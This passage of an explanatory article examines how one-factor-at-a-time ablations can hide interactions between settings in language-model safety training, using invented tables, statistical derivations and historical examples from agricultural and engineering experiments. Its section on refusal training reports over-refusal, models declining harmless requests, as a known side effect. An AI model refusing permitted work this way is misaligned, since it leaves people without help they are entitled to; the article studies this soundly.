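# Interaction effects hidden by one-factor-at-a-time ablations in safety training research

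## Factors, interactions and safety training

Safety training changes how a language model responds to harmful requests, or what dangerous knowledge it can supply. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers judge a safety-training method by running it and measuring the resulting model, often by the share of harmful requests it still answers. Each run depends on many settings. Researchers commonly study these by starting from one working configuration, changing a single setting, recording the result, and restoring that setting before changing the next. Statisticians call this a one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) design.

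A one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) study needs few runs and is easy to read, but it can miss interactions. Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and an OFAT study never runs the combinations that would show this. A change that looks harmless at the baseline may therefore do serious damage in a different configuration, and an improvement may disappear.

### What safety training changes in a model

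Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes which answers a model tends to give. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores the quality of any answer. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. RLHF works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid, whereas ordinary fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce example text piece by piece.

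Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a language model's score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving, a failure known as over-optimization. To limit this, the training algorithm usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference model, normally a copy saved before this stage of training began. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty, and a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has its own β.

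Refusal training has the narrower aim of making the model decline harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. The side effect is over-refusal, in which the model also declines harmless requests. Xue and colleagues say this happens because the model learns to associate refusal with innocent wording that happens to appear in the harmful queries, and then refuses benign questions that contain the same wording.

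Researchers therefore have to choose how much refusal data to include and which training method to use. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training set with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *RISA* (2026) cites the same work to caution that excessive safety tuning makes a model refuse safe prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse using three methods: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a preference-based method. Both the method and the model's architecture affected how the models compute a refusal internally. No method produced refusals that were at once spread across many components, easy to correct with small edits and harmless to general capability.

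*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as the targeted removal of specific knowledge while preserving all other capabilities. Developers work with a forget set, the material whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. *ConceptGuard* (2026) argues for going beyond refusal training because attackers can get around a refusal, while a model without the capability would have nothing for them to extract. It treats unlearning as a candidate solution, not a settled one, since some evidence suggests that current methods only obscure the knowledge.

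Unlearning can fail in two ways, which Peleg and colleagues call under-forgetting, when the knowledge resurfaces under a paraphrased question, and over-forgetting, when unrelated knowledge disappears too. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), concludes that reported outcomes depend on how researchers construct the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery. A comparison of two unlearning methods therefore involves several factors besides the training settings.

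### The settings an experimenter can change

A factor is anything an experimenter can set to different values, which are called its levels. The KL penalty is a factor, with β as its level. The learning rate is another factor, which scales each update of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The batch size is the number of examples used in each update, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 1,000 examples, a batch size of 10 and three epochs, training makes 300 updates. The data mix is the proportion of different kinds of examples, such as refusals and ordinary answers, and model size is the number of weights. Levels need not be numbers, so the choice between RLHF and DPO is also a factor.

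The effect of each factor may depend on the others. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs all affect how far the weights move during training, and the KL penalty limits that movement. Relaxing one constraint may therefore have little effect if another still restricts the weights.

### An invented example

Suppose a team trains models with two learning rates and two KL penalty strengths, and measures the share of harmful requests that each model answers. The figures below are invented.

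| | Strong KL penalty | Weak KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 4% | 5% |
| High learning rate | 6% | 30% |

An OFAT study with the low learning rate and the strong penalty as its baseline starts at 4%. The team raises the learning rate and gets 6%, an effect of +2 percentage points. They restore the learning rate, weaken the penalty and get 5%, an effect of +1. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7%. The true figure is 30%, but the team never measures it because OFAT tests only three of the four cells.

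A factorial design runs all four combinations. Raising the learning rate adds 2 points under the strong penalty and 25 under the weak one. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 25 − 2 = 23 points. Weakening the penalty adds 1 point at the low learning rate and 24 at the high one, which is also a difference of 23. The additive prediction of 7% is too low by the same amount.

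The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factors. For the learning rate, this is the average of 2 and 25, or 13.5 points. An OFAT study can therefore report the effect of the learning rate as 2 points, and a factorial study of the same system can report it as 13.5, without an arithmetic error in either. *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020), a statistics blog post, attributes the difference to how analysts code the levels. If the baseline level is 0 and the changed level is 1, the coefficient for one factor is its effect when the other is absent. If the levels are −1 and +1, the coefficient averages over the cases where the other factor is absent and present, so it includes part of what the 0/1 coding counts as interaction.

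The coding also changes the reported size of the interaction. With levels of −1 and +1, the usual coding in statistics, the textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* defines the interaction as half the difference of differences, here 11.5. A regression on the same values halves the figure again, to 5.75, because going from −1 to +1 is a move of two units. *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes this second halving in its definition of an effect, which would put the learning rate's main effect at 6.75 instead of 13.5. Anyone comparing interactions across papers needs to know which convention each paper uses.

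### Changes of size and changes of sign

In the invented table, the low learning rate is safer under either penalty, and the strong penalty is safer at either learning rate. The interaction changes how much safer these settings are, but not which setting is safer.

If the 30% were 3% instead, raising the learning rate would still add 2 points under the strong penalty but would subtract 2 under the weak one. This is a crossover interaction, meaning that the effect changes sign. As a difference of differences it is only 4 points, against 23 before, but this time it makes the OFAT study's recommendation wrong. The team would still measure +2 and +1 and recommend leaving both settings alone, although changing both now gives the best of the four results. The learning rate's main effect is exactly zero, so averaging over the table would hide the reversal too.

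Medical statisticians make the same distinction when they ask which patients should get which treatment. Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015), in *Quint*, call an interaction quantitative if one treatment is better in every group and only the size of its advantage varies, and qualitative if the ranking of treatments differs between groups. A doctor can give every patient the same treatment if the interaction is quantitative, but some patients would be worse off if it is qualitative. Similarly, if DPO is safer than RLHF at one learning rate and less safe at another, neither method is safer in general.

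An interaction that changes only the size of an effect can still do harm. A team might accept a slightly higher rate of harmful responses in return for faster training, make both changes in the original table expecting a rate of 7%, and release a model that answers 30% of harmful requests. An interaction can also be a crossover for only one factor. If the fourth cell were 5.5%, the high learning rate would be worse under both penalties, but weakening the penalty would increase harmful responses at the low learning rate and slightly reduce them at the high one.

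### Three faults that look alike

A safety finding may fail to replicate in a new setting because the original study missed an interaction, because its baseline was tuned less well than the method it favoured, or because its result was noise. These faults call for different remedies, but a reader cannot tell from the failed result alone which one is responsible.

The study in the invented table missed an interaction because it measured effects only at the baseline, where they are real. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) avoids a standard OFAT ablation because changing one component at a time will not reveal that two components help only in combination. Pretraining studies have measured such interactions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated the savings in computing power from several improvements separately. Multiplying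 the estimates predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual combination gave 7.9-fold. In *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), the interaction between the learning rate and a second training setting accounted for 24% of the variation in results at 1.43 billion weights, against 11% for the separate effects of the two settings. At 380 million weights, main effects explained most of the variation. These results establish that large interactions occur in language-model training, but they provide little evidence about how common such interactions are in safety training, where the data, objectives and measures are different.

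A badly tuned baseline makes a comparison unfair. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, distinguishes the settings whose effect a study is meant to measure from nuisance hyperparameters, which researchers must tune separately for each option if the comparison is to be fair. The learning rate is the standard example, because its best value tends to shift whenever something else changes. If one treats the two penalties in the invented table as rival methods and the learning rate as a nuisance hyperparameter, the weak-penalty method looks 24 points worse at the high learning rate. When each method uses its own best learning rate, the gap shrinks to one point, 5% against 4%.

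Strictly speaking, the method and the learning rate also interact. The two faults differ in whether anyone would use the neglected combination. Nobody needs to know how a method performs at a learning rate that suits it badly, so tuning the learning rate separately for each method is enough. If developers use both levels of a factor, tuning doesn't solve the problem, and the study has to report results for both. Google also warns that the more nuisance settings researchers try to tune, the greater the risk that they tune none of them well enough, and that any setting they hold fixed adds a caveat to the conclusion.

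Ablations are prone to this fault because researchers remove or change one component of a method to see what it contributes, usually after choosing the remaining settings with that component in place. *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026), a study of models that combine several kinds of data, says that such ablations can mislead. The study re-tuned the settings for an ablation on synthetic data but found exhaustive re-tuning too expensive on its largest real dataset. Tuning also mattered for DPO, which by Lambert's account appeared in May 2023 but produced no clearly influential model until later that year, when several groups found that it needed a lower learning rate. A comparison run that summer could easily have led researchers to dismiss it.

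Re-tests in neighbouring fields suggest that weak baselines are common. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning and reasoning. The claimed gains did not appear, because the papers had reported scores for the untrained models well below those already on record. It also cites McGreivy and Hakim, who examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than numerical methods, and found that 60 had under-reported the numerical baseline.

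Noise can produce a difference even when there is no interaction and the comparison is fair. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed can give different rates of harmful responses. If runs within a single cell of the invented table typically varied by 2 points, the OFAT effects of +2 and +1 could be noise alone, but the interaction of 23 points would still be far larger than the noise. Estimating that variation directly requires replication, which means running the same combination of settings more than once, so a study with one run per cell cannot do it. A faulty measure, such as an automated judge that scores certain answers wrongly, can also create an apparent difference that is not in the model.

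The remaining questions are how often safety findings rest on single-factor sweeps and how often that changes the conclusion. Published papers are enough to answer the first, but the second requires new experiments that run the missing combinations, tune each option fairly and repeat the runs often enough to rule out luck.

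## What changing one factor at a time can and cannot detect

Statisticians have argued about one-factor-at-a-time designs for a century, starting with agricultural trials. Frey's *Experiments*, slides for a 2010 MIT course, begins the history with a 1926 article by E. J. Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. Russell advised experimenters to ask nature only one question at a time. Ronald Fisher, the station's statistician, disagreed in the same journal later that year. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he argued that a single question often cannot be answered if the experimenter ignores some related matter. For example, a fertiliser's benefit may depend on the variety of wheat, so a trial with one variety cannot show whether farmers in general should buy it.

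Fisher argued that factorial experiments need fewer trials than OFAT experiments and support more general conclusions. A factorial experiment measures several factors, and how they combine, with as many trials as an OFAT experiment would need to measure one of them equally well. It also tests each factor under a range of conditions. Fisher developed this second point in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), and Walker repeated it for agronomists in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments* (1938). Walker wrote that varying the other factors during an experiment gives a conclusion "a wider inductive basis" than any amount of work that holds them constant.

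By the end of the century this was the textbook view. *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* (Czitrom, 1999) argued that varying factors together is more efficient whenever there are two or more to study. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006), an MIT doctoral thesis, lists the standard objections to OFAT: it needs more runs for the same precision, it cannot estimate some interactions, its conclusions may not generalise, and it can miss the best settings. OFAT is also vulnerable to drift. If a team changes its evaluation software halfway through a sweep, it may attribute the resulting difference to whichever factor it was testing at the time.

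### Why repeating the runs does not remove the bias

Suppose there are two factors, each with a low level coded −1 and a high level coded +1. The expected result in any of the four cells is

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the levels, β₀ is the average of the four cells, β₁ and β₂ describe the separate effects of the factors, and β₁₂ describes their interaction. (These numbered coefficients have nothing to do with the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.) The main effect of factor 1 is 2β₁, since its level moves by two units.

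An OFAT experimenter whose baseline is low on both factors changes factor 1 and subtracts:

y(+1, −1) − y(−1, −1) = (β₀ + β₁ − β₂ − β₁₂) − (β₀ − β₁ − β₂ + β₁₂) = 2β₁ − 2β₁₂

The effect measured by changing one factor at a time (OFAT) mixes the factor's main effect with the interaction. In the invented table of learning rates and KL penalties, the four rates of harmful responses were 4%, 6%, 5% and 30%. These give a learning-rate coefficient, β₁, of 6.75 and an interaction coefficient, β₁₂, of 5.75. The OFAT effect of the learning rate is therefore 2 × (6.75 − 5.75) = 2 percentage points, while its main effect is 2 × 6.75 = 13.5 points.

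Repeating the two runs with more seeds makes the estimated difference more precise but cannot separate the main effect from the interaction. If the noise in a single run has variance σ² and the team runs each cell n times, the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n, so the estimate converges on 2 points as n grows. But a main effect of 2 points with no interaction would give the same result, as would infinitely many other pairs of values, because the team has one equation with two unknowns. Only runs at the other penalty level supply the second equation. The effect of the learning rate there is 2β₁ + 2β₁₂, or 25 points, and the two results together determine both coefficients.

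The bias can also make an important factor appear to have no effect. If β₁ and β₁₂ are equal, the OFAT effect is exactly zero. For example, if the high learning rate with the strong penalty gave 4% instead of 6% in the invented table, raising the learning rate would do nothing at the baseline but add 25 points under the weak penalty. Many teams save runs by sweeping each setting alone and then testing combinations of only the settings that mattered. They would drop the learning rate here before trying the dangerous combination. If β₁ is positive and β₁₂ is larger, the OFAT effect has the opposite sign to the main effect.

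With more factors, each OFAT effect combines more terms. If the baseline sets every factor to its low level, the OFAT effect of factor 1 is twice β₁, minus twice the sum of its two-factor interactions, plus twice the sum of its three-factor interactions, and so on with alternating signs. In a ten-factor system, factor 1 has nine two-factor and 36 three-factor interactions. These terms may largely cancel, but an OFAT study provides no way to check.

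Industrial experiments have found interactions as strong as the one in the invented example. The statistician George Box described an experiment at the bearing maker SKF in which the relative life of a bearing was 18 with the standard settings, 23 with a different outer ring shape and 21 with a different heat treatment. With both changes, it would have been 26 if the two gains had simply added, but it was 106. Manufacturers had made similar bearings for decades without discovering this, which Box attributed to most engineers changing one factor at a time.

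The OFAT figure is still correct at its own baseline, but when the interaction is large, a main effect averages over unlike cases and may describe none of them. A developer choosing a configuration needs the learning rate's separate effects, 2 and 25 points, more than their average. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, calls the concept of marginality essential for interpreting factorial data. In practice, marginality means looking at an interaction before the main effects of the factors in it.

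### What equal precision costs

Fisher's efficiency argument rests on how many runs contribute to each estimate. In a full factorial with three two-level factors, each main effect is the difference between the average of four runs and the average of the other four, so its variance is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. An OFAT effect estimated from two single runs has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², four times as large. To match the factorial's precision, the OFAT experimenter must run the baseline and each of the three changed configurations four times, for a total of 16 runs compared with the factorial's 8.

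The gap widens with more factors. With five factors, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations takes 16 runs. Each main effect is estimated by comparing eight runs with the other eight, which gives a variance of σ²/4. OFAT needs eight repeats of six configurations, or 48 runs, to match this. In general, a balanced two-level design with N runs and k factors gives the same precision for main effects as (k + 1)N/2 OFAT runs, because every factorial run is used to estimate every effect, while an OFAT run away from the baseline is used to estimate only one.

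These totals slightly overstate the number of runs OFAT needs. All of its comparisons share the baseline, so extra baseline runs improve every estimate. For three factors, six baseline runs and three runs of each change give the required variance with 15 runs in total. For five factors, 12 baseline runs and six of each change give it with 42.

| Factors | Balanced design | OFAT, equal repeats | OFAT, extra baseline repeats |
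|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 runs (all combinations) | 16 runs | 15 runs |
| 5 | 16 runs (half of the combinations) | 48 runs | 42 runs |

With the same budget of eight runs for seven factors, a balanced design estimates each effect with a quarter of the variance of a single OFAT pass, as Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) point out in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*.

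A full factorial saves runs over OFAT only where noise matters. If a run always gave the same result, one run per configuration would be enough, and ten factors would take 11 OFAT runs against 1,024 for the full factorial. Large factorials made some people distrust designed experiments altogether. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, Box recalls proposing designed experiments at the British chemical company ICI in 1948 and meeting derision. The chemists and engineers said they had already tried them, meaning a few enormous one-shot factorials that teams had started before he arrived. These covered every factor anyone thought important, each at several levels across its whole range.

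### Aliasing and resolution

Fractional factorial designs avoid the enormous experiment by running a balanced selection of the combinations, and they pay for it with aliasing. A third factor in the invented system shows how. Suppose the team also varies the share of refusal data, which in this system has no effect at all, and can afford only four of the eight combinations. They choose these four:

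| Learning rate | KL penalty | Refusal data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−) | Strong (−) | High share (+) | 4% |
| High (+) | Strong (−) | Low share (−) | 6% |
| Low (−) | Weak (+) | Low share (−) | 5% |
| High (+) | Weak (+) | High share (+) | 30% |

Each factor is high in two runs and low in two, and each pair of factors appears in all four combinations. To estimate the effect of refusal data, the team compares the average of the two runs with a high share (17%) to the average of the two with a low share (5.5%). The difference is 11.5 points, so they would conclude that refusal data makes the model considerably more dangerous, even though it has no effect.

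The apparent 11.5-point effect of refusal data is half of the 23-point interaction between the learning rate and the penalty. In every row, the sign for refusal data is the product of the other two signs, so the same calculation gives both the main effect of refusal data and that interaction. An OFAT sweep would have avoided this mistake, because changing the refusal data alone at the baseline has no effect. In this case, the small balanced design is worse than the method it was supposed to replace.

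Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution. In a resolution III design, like the one above, the estimate of a main effect can include a two-factor interaction. Resolution IV separates main effects from two-factor interactions but leaves some of those interactions indistinguishable from each other. Resolution V separates all main effects and two-factor interactions from each other, but their estimates can still include interactions of three or more factors.

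The half fraction for five factors can reach resolution V. The experimenter writes out all 16 combinations of the first four factors and sets the fifth to the product of their signs. The 16 runs give estimates of 16 quantities: the overall average, five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions. These estimates use up all the data, so the team still needs some repeated runs to estimate the noise, and testing ten interactions raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers have also run fractional factorials on language models, though each run costs much more than in most engineering work.

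A team can also start with a small number of runs and improve the design later. Li describes folding over, in which an experimenter who has run eight combinations of seven factors adds eight more with every level reversed. This raises the resolution from III to IV. In the four-run example, the reversed runs are the missing half of the full factorial, and adding them makes the apparent effect of refusal data disappear.

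Fractional designs therefore rest on a judgement about which interactions are small. Fisher had recommended this kind of trade-off in 1926, when he advised giving up information on points that the experimenter confidently believed to be unimportant. Box, in *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, describes a game in which one player picks a strategy for exploring an unknown system and a devil's advocate then picks the system. The advocate picks a system with large interactions if the player changes one factor at a time, and one with large three-factor interactions if the player uses fractional factorials. A safety researcher using either method assumes that the system is not the one the advocate would choose. A resolution V design requires a weaker assumption, since it allows any pair of factors to interact.

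### How much of the space a sweep covers

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni made a geometric case against OFAT in 2010. If each of k factors is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the baseline at the midpoint, the possible configurations fill a k-dimensional cube centred on the baseline. Changing one factor at a time moves along lines through the centre parallel to the edges, so every configuration in the sweep lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions (a circle in a square), 52% in three, 16% in five and about 0.25% in ten. Almost all of a ten-dimensional cube therefore lies outside the ball, towards the corners, where several factors are far from the baseline at once.

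When each factor has two levels, a one-factor-at-a-time study of five factors covers six of the 32 possible combinations, or 19%. With ten factors, it covers 11 of 1,024, or about 1%.

These figures show where the runs are, but not whether the rest of the space would give unexpected results. If the effects add up, varying one factor at a time is enough to predict every corner. No other arrangement of 11 runs could fill ten dimensions either. The volume argument is therefore convincing only alongside evidence that effects do not add up.

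There is also evidence that the number of settings that matter is often smaller than the total. *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (Moosbauer, Binder et al., 2021) reports that a small subset of a machine learning method's settings is usually enough to approximate how its performance varies. If only three of ten settings matter, the relevant fraction is 52% rather than 0.25%. But it is hard for an OFAT experimenter to identify those three, because a setting that matters can appear to have no effect at the baseline.

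### The case for changing one factor at a time

In 1947, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage objected to factorial designs because they use runs on regions of no interest. They argued that someone looking for the best settings should choose each run based on the previous results. Cuthbert Daniel, an industrial statistician, added in 1973 that scientists who change one factor at a time see and react to their data sooner. But he said the method teaches them much only if the effects are at least three or four times the random error of a trial.

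*A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods*, an early study, supported the first half of Friedman and Savage's argument more than it supported OFAT. It compared two sequential methods with two that fixed all their runs in advance, on problems with two factors, and the sequential methods did better. The better of those two was steepest ascent, which moves all the factors at once in the direction of fastest improvement, and changing one variable at a time came second. Much of the benefit evidently comes from adapting to results, which an experimenter can also do with a series of small factorials.

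The modern defence concerns adaptive OFAT, in which the experimenter measures a baseline, then changes one factor at a time and keeps a change only if it improves on the best result so far. Frey and colleagues illustrate it with seven factors and made-up scores. The baseline scores 6.5. Changing factor A gives 7.5, so A stays changed. Changing B then gives 6.7 and changing C gives 6.9. Both scores beat the baseline but not 7.5, so both changes are reversed. Changing D gives 10.1, so D stays changed. The remaining three changes each lower the score slightly, and the search ends after eight runs with A and D changed.

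Frey and colleagues tested the procedure on 27 published full factorial experiments from engineering, which together measured 66 outcomes. Because these experiments covered every combination of factor settings, the team could simulate any other strategy by looking up the results it would have produced. They compared adaptive OFAT with fractional designs of resolution III or higher, giving both the same number of runs. They added varying amounts of artificial noise and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

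One of the experiments involved spraying an alumina coating onto metal by detonating gas in a barrel, with the aim of low porosity. On average, a low detonation frequency gave 4.7% porosity and a high one 6.3%. But that advantage came entirely from runs with a high flow of carrier gas. When the flow was low, the high frequency was slightly better, and the best of the 16 combinations, with 1.02% porosity, used the high frequency. Selecting each factor's level by its main effect in the fractional design led to the low frequency every time, and to a final porosity of 2.13% or 2.17%. Without noise, adaptive OFAT averaged about 1.5% and sometimes found the best combination.

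The success of adaptive one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) testing depended on the order of the steps. From one starting point in the published data, with a porosity of 9.57%, a single pass that tests the gas flow first and the frequency second ends at 1.02%. A pass that tests the frequency first, while the flow is still high, selects the low frequency and ends at 2.13%. Adaptive OFAT also did worse with noise. When the noise was as large as the variation due to the factors, it achieved 52% of the possible improvement, while the fractional design stayed at roughly 75%.

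The table gives the average results for all 66 outcomes, as percentages of the possible improvement. The rows group the outcomes by how much of the variation due to the factors came from interactions, and the columns give the size of the noise relative to that variation. The first number in each cell is for adaptive OFAT and the second for the fractional design.

| Share due to interactions | No noise | Noise half as large | Noise equally large |
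|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| 10% to 25% | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| 25% to 50% | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Over 50% | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

In the simulations, adaptive OFAT has an advantage at every noise level when interactions are strong, but only at low noise when they are weak. It still finds less of the possible improvement when interactions are strong than when they are weak. Summaries of this defence sometimes list weak interactions among the conditions that favour OFAT, which these results contradict.

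The explanation lies in the same mixture that biases OFAT as an estimate. Frey and Wang worked it out in 2006, using a model with n two-level factors whose main effects, two-factor interactions and noise are independent random quantities with standard deviations σ_ME, σ_INT and σ_ε. Frey sets out the theorems. The first comparison secures an expected gain from the factor's main effect of

√(2/π) × σ_ME² / √(σ_ME² + (n − 1)σ_INT² + σ_ε²/2)

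and a further gain from each of its n − 1 interactions, given by the same expression with σ_INT² in place of σ_ME² on top. The interactions contribute because the comparison measures the total consequence of the change in the present configuration. An experimenter who wants to know the main effect has the wrong number, but one who wants to know whether to keep the change has exactly the right one.

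The advantage from any single interaction is modest. With seven factors, interactions half as large as the main effects and noise a quarter as large, Frey's formula gives about a 60% chance that the interaction between the first two factors ends up helping, compared with 50% for settings chosen at random. The gains add up because there are many interactions.

The fractional design was also a weak baseline. It used few runs, and its levels were chosen from the estimated main effects alone. Strong interactions could distort those estimates, and the best combination was often not the one that the main effects favoured. A full factorial tests every combination, including the best one, and a resolution V design would have revealed the pairwise interactions. Frey and colleagues acknowledge other methods, most of which need substantially more runs, and limit their quantitative conclusions to systems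 with six factors or fewer.

Changing one factor at a time can make errors in an experiment easier to notice, a benefit that comparisons of run counts leave out. Frey reports an experiment in which 54 people, nearly all working engineers, tuned a design using a simulation with a deliberate flaw. Fourteen of the 27 who changed one factor at a time noticed that something was wrong, compared with one of the 27 who used an eight-run design that changed many factors together. After a single change, an engineer can compare the result with what they expect from physical intuition. A bug in a training script may be easier to spot for the same reason.

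Adaptive OFAT is thus a reasonable choice for a team that can do only a few runs, has little noise and wants a better configuration, but it doesn't show why that configuration is better. In the seven-factor illustration, D improved the score by 2.6 after A had been changed. The runs don't show what D would do alone or whether A still helps with D in place. An engineer who only wants a better coating may not need to know, but a safety paper that credits a refusal rate to one component of a method makes a causal claim. Other developers will rely on that claim when they add the component to models with different settings.

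Adaptive OFAT works by keeping each change that improves the result. In the usual sweep or ablation, researchers instead restore each setting before changing the next, so the search never moves towards a better region. The results also don't show how the settings combine, as those of a factorial experiment would.

### How common interactions are in other fields

After a century of argument, it is still unclear how often interactions are large enough to matter. Frey and colleagues' collection gives a rough answer for engineering. Interactions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation due to the factors in 31 of the 66 outcomes (47%), and for more than half of it in 21 (32%).

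Both figures are probably too high. Some of the experiments had only one run per combination, and the team counted everything the main effects did not explain, including noise, as interaction. Some of the outcomes were also measures of spread, which are hard to estimate from a few runs. In an experiment on light bulbs, interactions made up 3% of the variation due to the factors for average bulb life and 87% for the variability of bulb life. Without the seven measures of spread, 24 of 59 outcomes, or 41%, are still above the one-quarter mark. The light bulb experiment also illustrates that the strength of an interaction depends on which outcome is measured. Interactions could likewise differ in strength between a safety-trained model's average rate of harmful answers and its worst result across several attacks.

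Li analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments (also reported in Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) and confirmed three regularities that experimenters had long relied on, but advises caution in using them. Effect sparsity means that only a few of the possible effects are large. Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones. Effect heredity means that an interaction is rarely important unless at least one of its factors has an important main effect.

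Heredity concerns main effects, which are averaged over the settings of the other factors. An OFAT sweep measures each factor's effect only at the baseline settings of the others, so heredity does not justify testing factors singly and then combining the active ones. Both factors in the invented table have large main effects, 13.5 and 12.5 points, but changing either one alone from the baseline has almost no effect.

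Li also found a new regularity. Interactions mostly raised an outcome further when experimenters used the main effects to raise it, but mostly worked against them when they used the main effects to lower it. If attack success rates behaved the same way, two safeguards together would achieve less than the sum of their separate reductions. Sometimes this is unavoidable because a rate cannot fall below zero. For example, two safeguards that separately cut a 40% rate by 20 and 25 percentage points cannot together cut it by 45.

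Whether these regularities carry over to model training depends on their causes, which Li traces partly to the experimenters. Sparsity reflects what people do not yet know when they choose which factors to test. Hierarchy arises partly because engineers usually make small refinements, and most smooth systems respond almost linearly over a short enough range. Sweeps in machine learning are often much wider. Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, describe an example where weight decay ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, a factor of 100,000. There is less reason to expect main effects to dominate over such a wide range.

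Novello and colleagues also describe two ways in which the settings of a neural network depend on each other. Some interact strongly, as when a network benefits from growing deeper and wider by similar factors. Others are conditional, meaning they have no effect unless another setting has a particular value. For example, the momentum settings of the Adam optimiser, a standard method for updating weights, do nothing if training uses a different optimiser. Likewise, β has no effect in safety training unless the run uses a KL penalty or an objective that contains β, such as DPO's. Conditional settings interact by definition, though no researcher would find that surprising.

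Sparsity has the best support of these regularities in machine learning, since it agrees with what Moosbauer and colleagues say about small subsets of settings. Hierarchy has weaker support. In the larger model of the pretraining study *Mix, Don't Tune*, the interaction accounted for 24% of the variation and the main effects for 11%. Taking those two figures alone, the interaction's share is 24/35, or 69%, which would put the larger model among the most interactive third of Frey's engineering outcomes. The smaller model, in which main effects dominated, would belong in a less interactive group. One study cannot establish a rate for model training, but a change of that size between two models is a reason not to borrow a single rate from engineering. It also means that a team that finds little interaction in a small model cannot assume the same of a large one.

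## Apparent interactions caused by the measure, the judge or chance

A factorial experiment on safety training can show an interaction even when neither setting changes what the other does to the model. Researchers measure safety by having a judge, usually another language model, label each answer, and then comparing the rates of harmful answers from a few training runs. The choice of scale, the judge's mistakes and the variation between runs can each produce such an apparent interaction.

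### Points, ratios and log-odds

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in a way judged unsafe. Suppose adding new training data raises the ASR from 2% to 4% in a small model and from 20% to 40% in a large one. The effect is 2 percentage points in the small model and 20 in the large one, an interaction of 18 points. But the ASR doubles in both models, so there is no interaction if the effect is measured as a ratio.

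Statisticians often prefer a third scale, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because it has no upper or lower limit:

small model: ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.18 + 3.89 = 0.71

large model: ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −0.41 + 1.39 = 0.98

On this scale, the effect in the large model is about 1.4 times the effect in the small one, but measured in points it is ten times as large.

The ratio result also depends on whether researchers count harmful or safe answers. The share of requests handled safely falls from 98% to 96% in the small model, a factor of 0.98, and from 80% to 60% in the large one, a factor of 0.75, so the interaction reappears when researchers count safe answers. In log-odds, switching from harmful to safe answers only reverses the signs of the effects.

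The number of attempts per request also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Those quantities depend partly on how a study combines repeated attempts. Some studies count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. If each request got ten independent attempts at the rates above, the ASR would rise from 18.3% to 33.5% in the small model and from 89.3% to 99.4% in the large one.

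| Scale | Effect in small model | Effect in large model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, one attempt | +2 | +20 | +18 |
| Ratio, one attempt | ×2 | ×2 | none |
| Log-odds, one attempt | +0.71 | +0.98 | +0.27 |
| Percentage points, ten attempts | +15.2 | +10.1 | −5.1 |

The models are the same in every row, yet the last row would support the opposite conclusion to the first.

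### Removable interactions and crossovers

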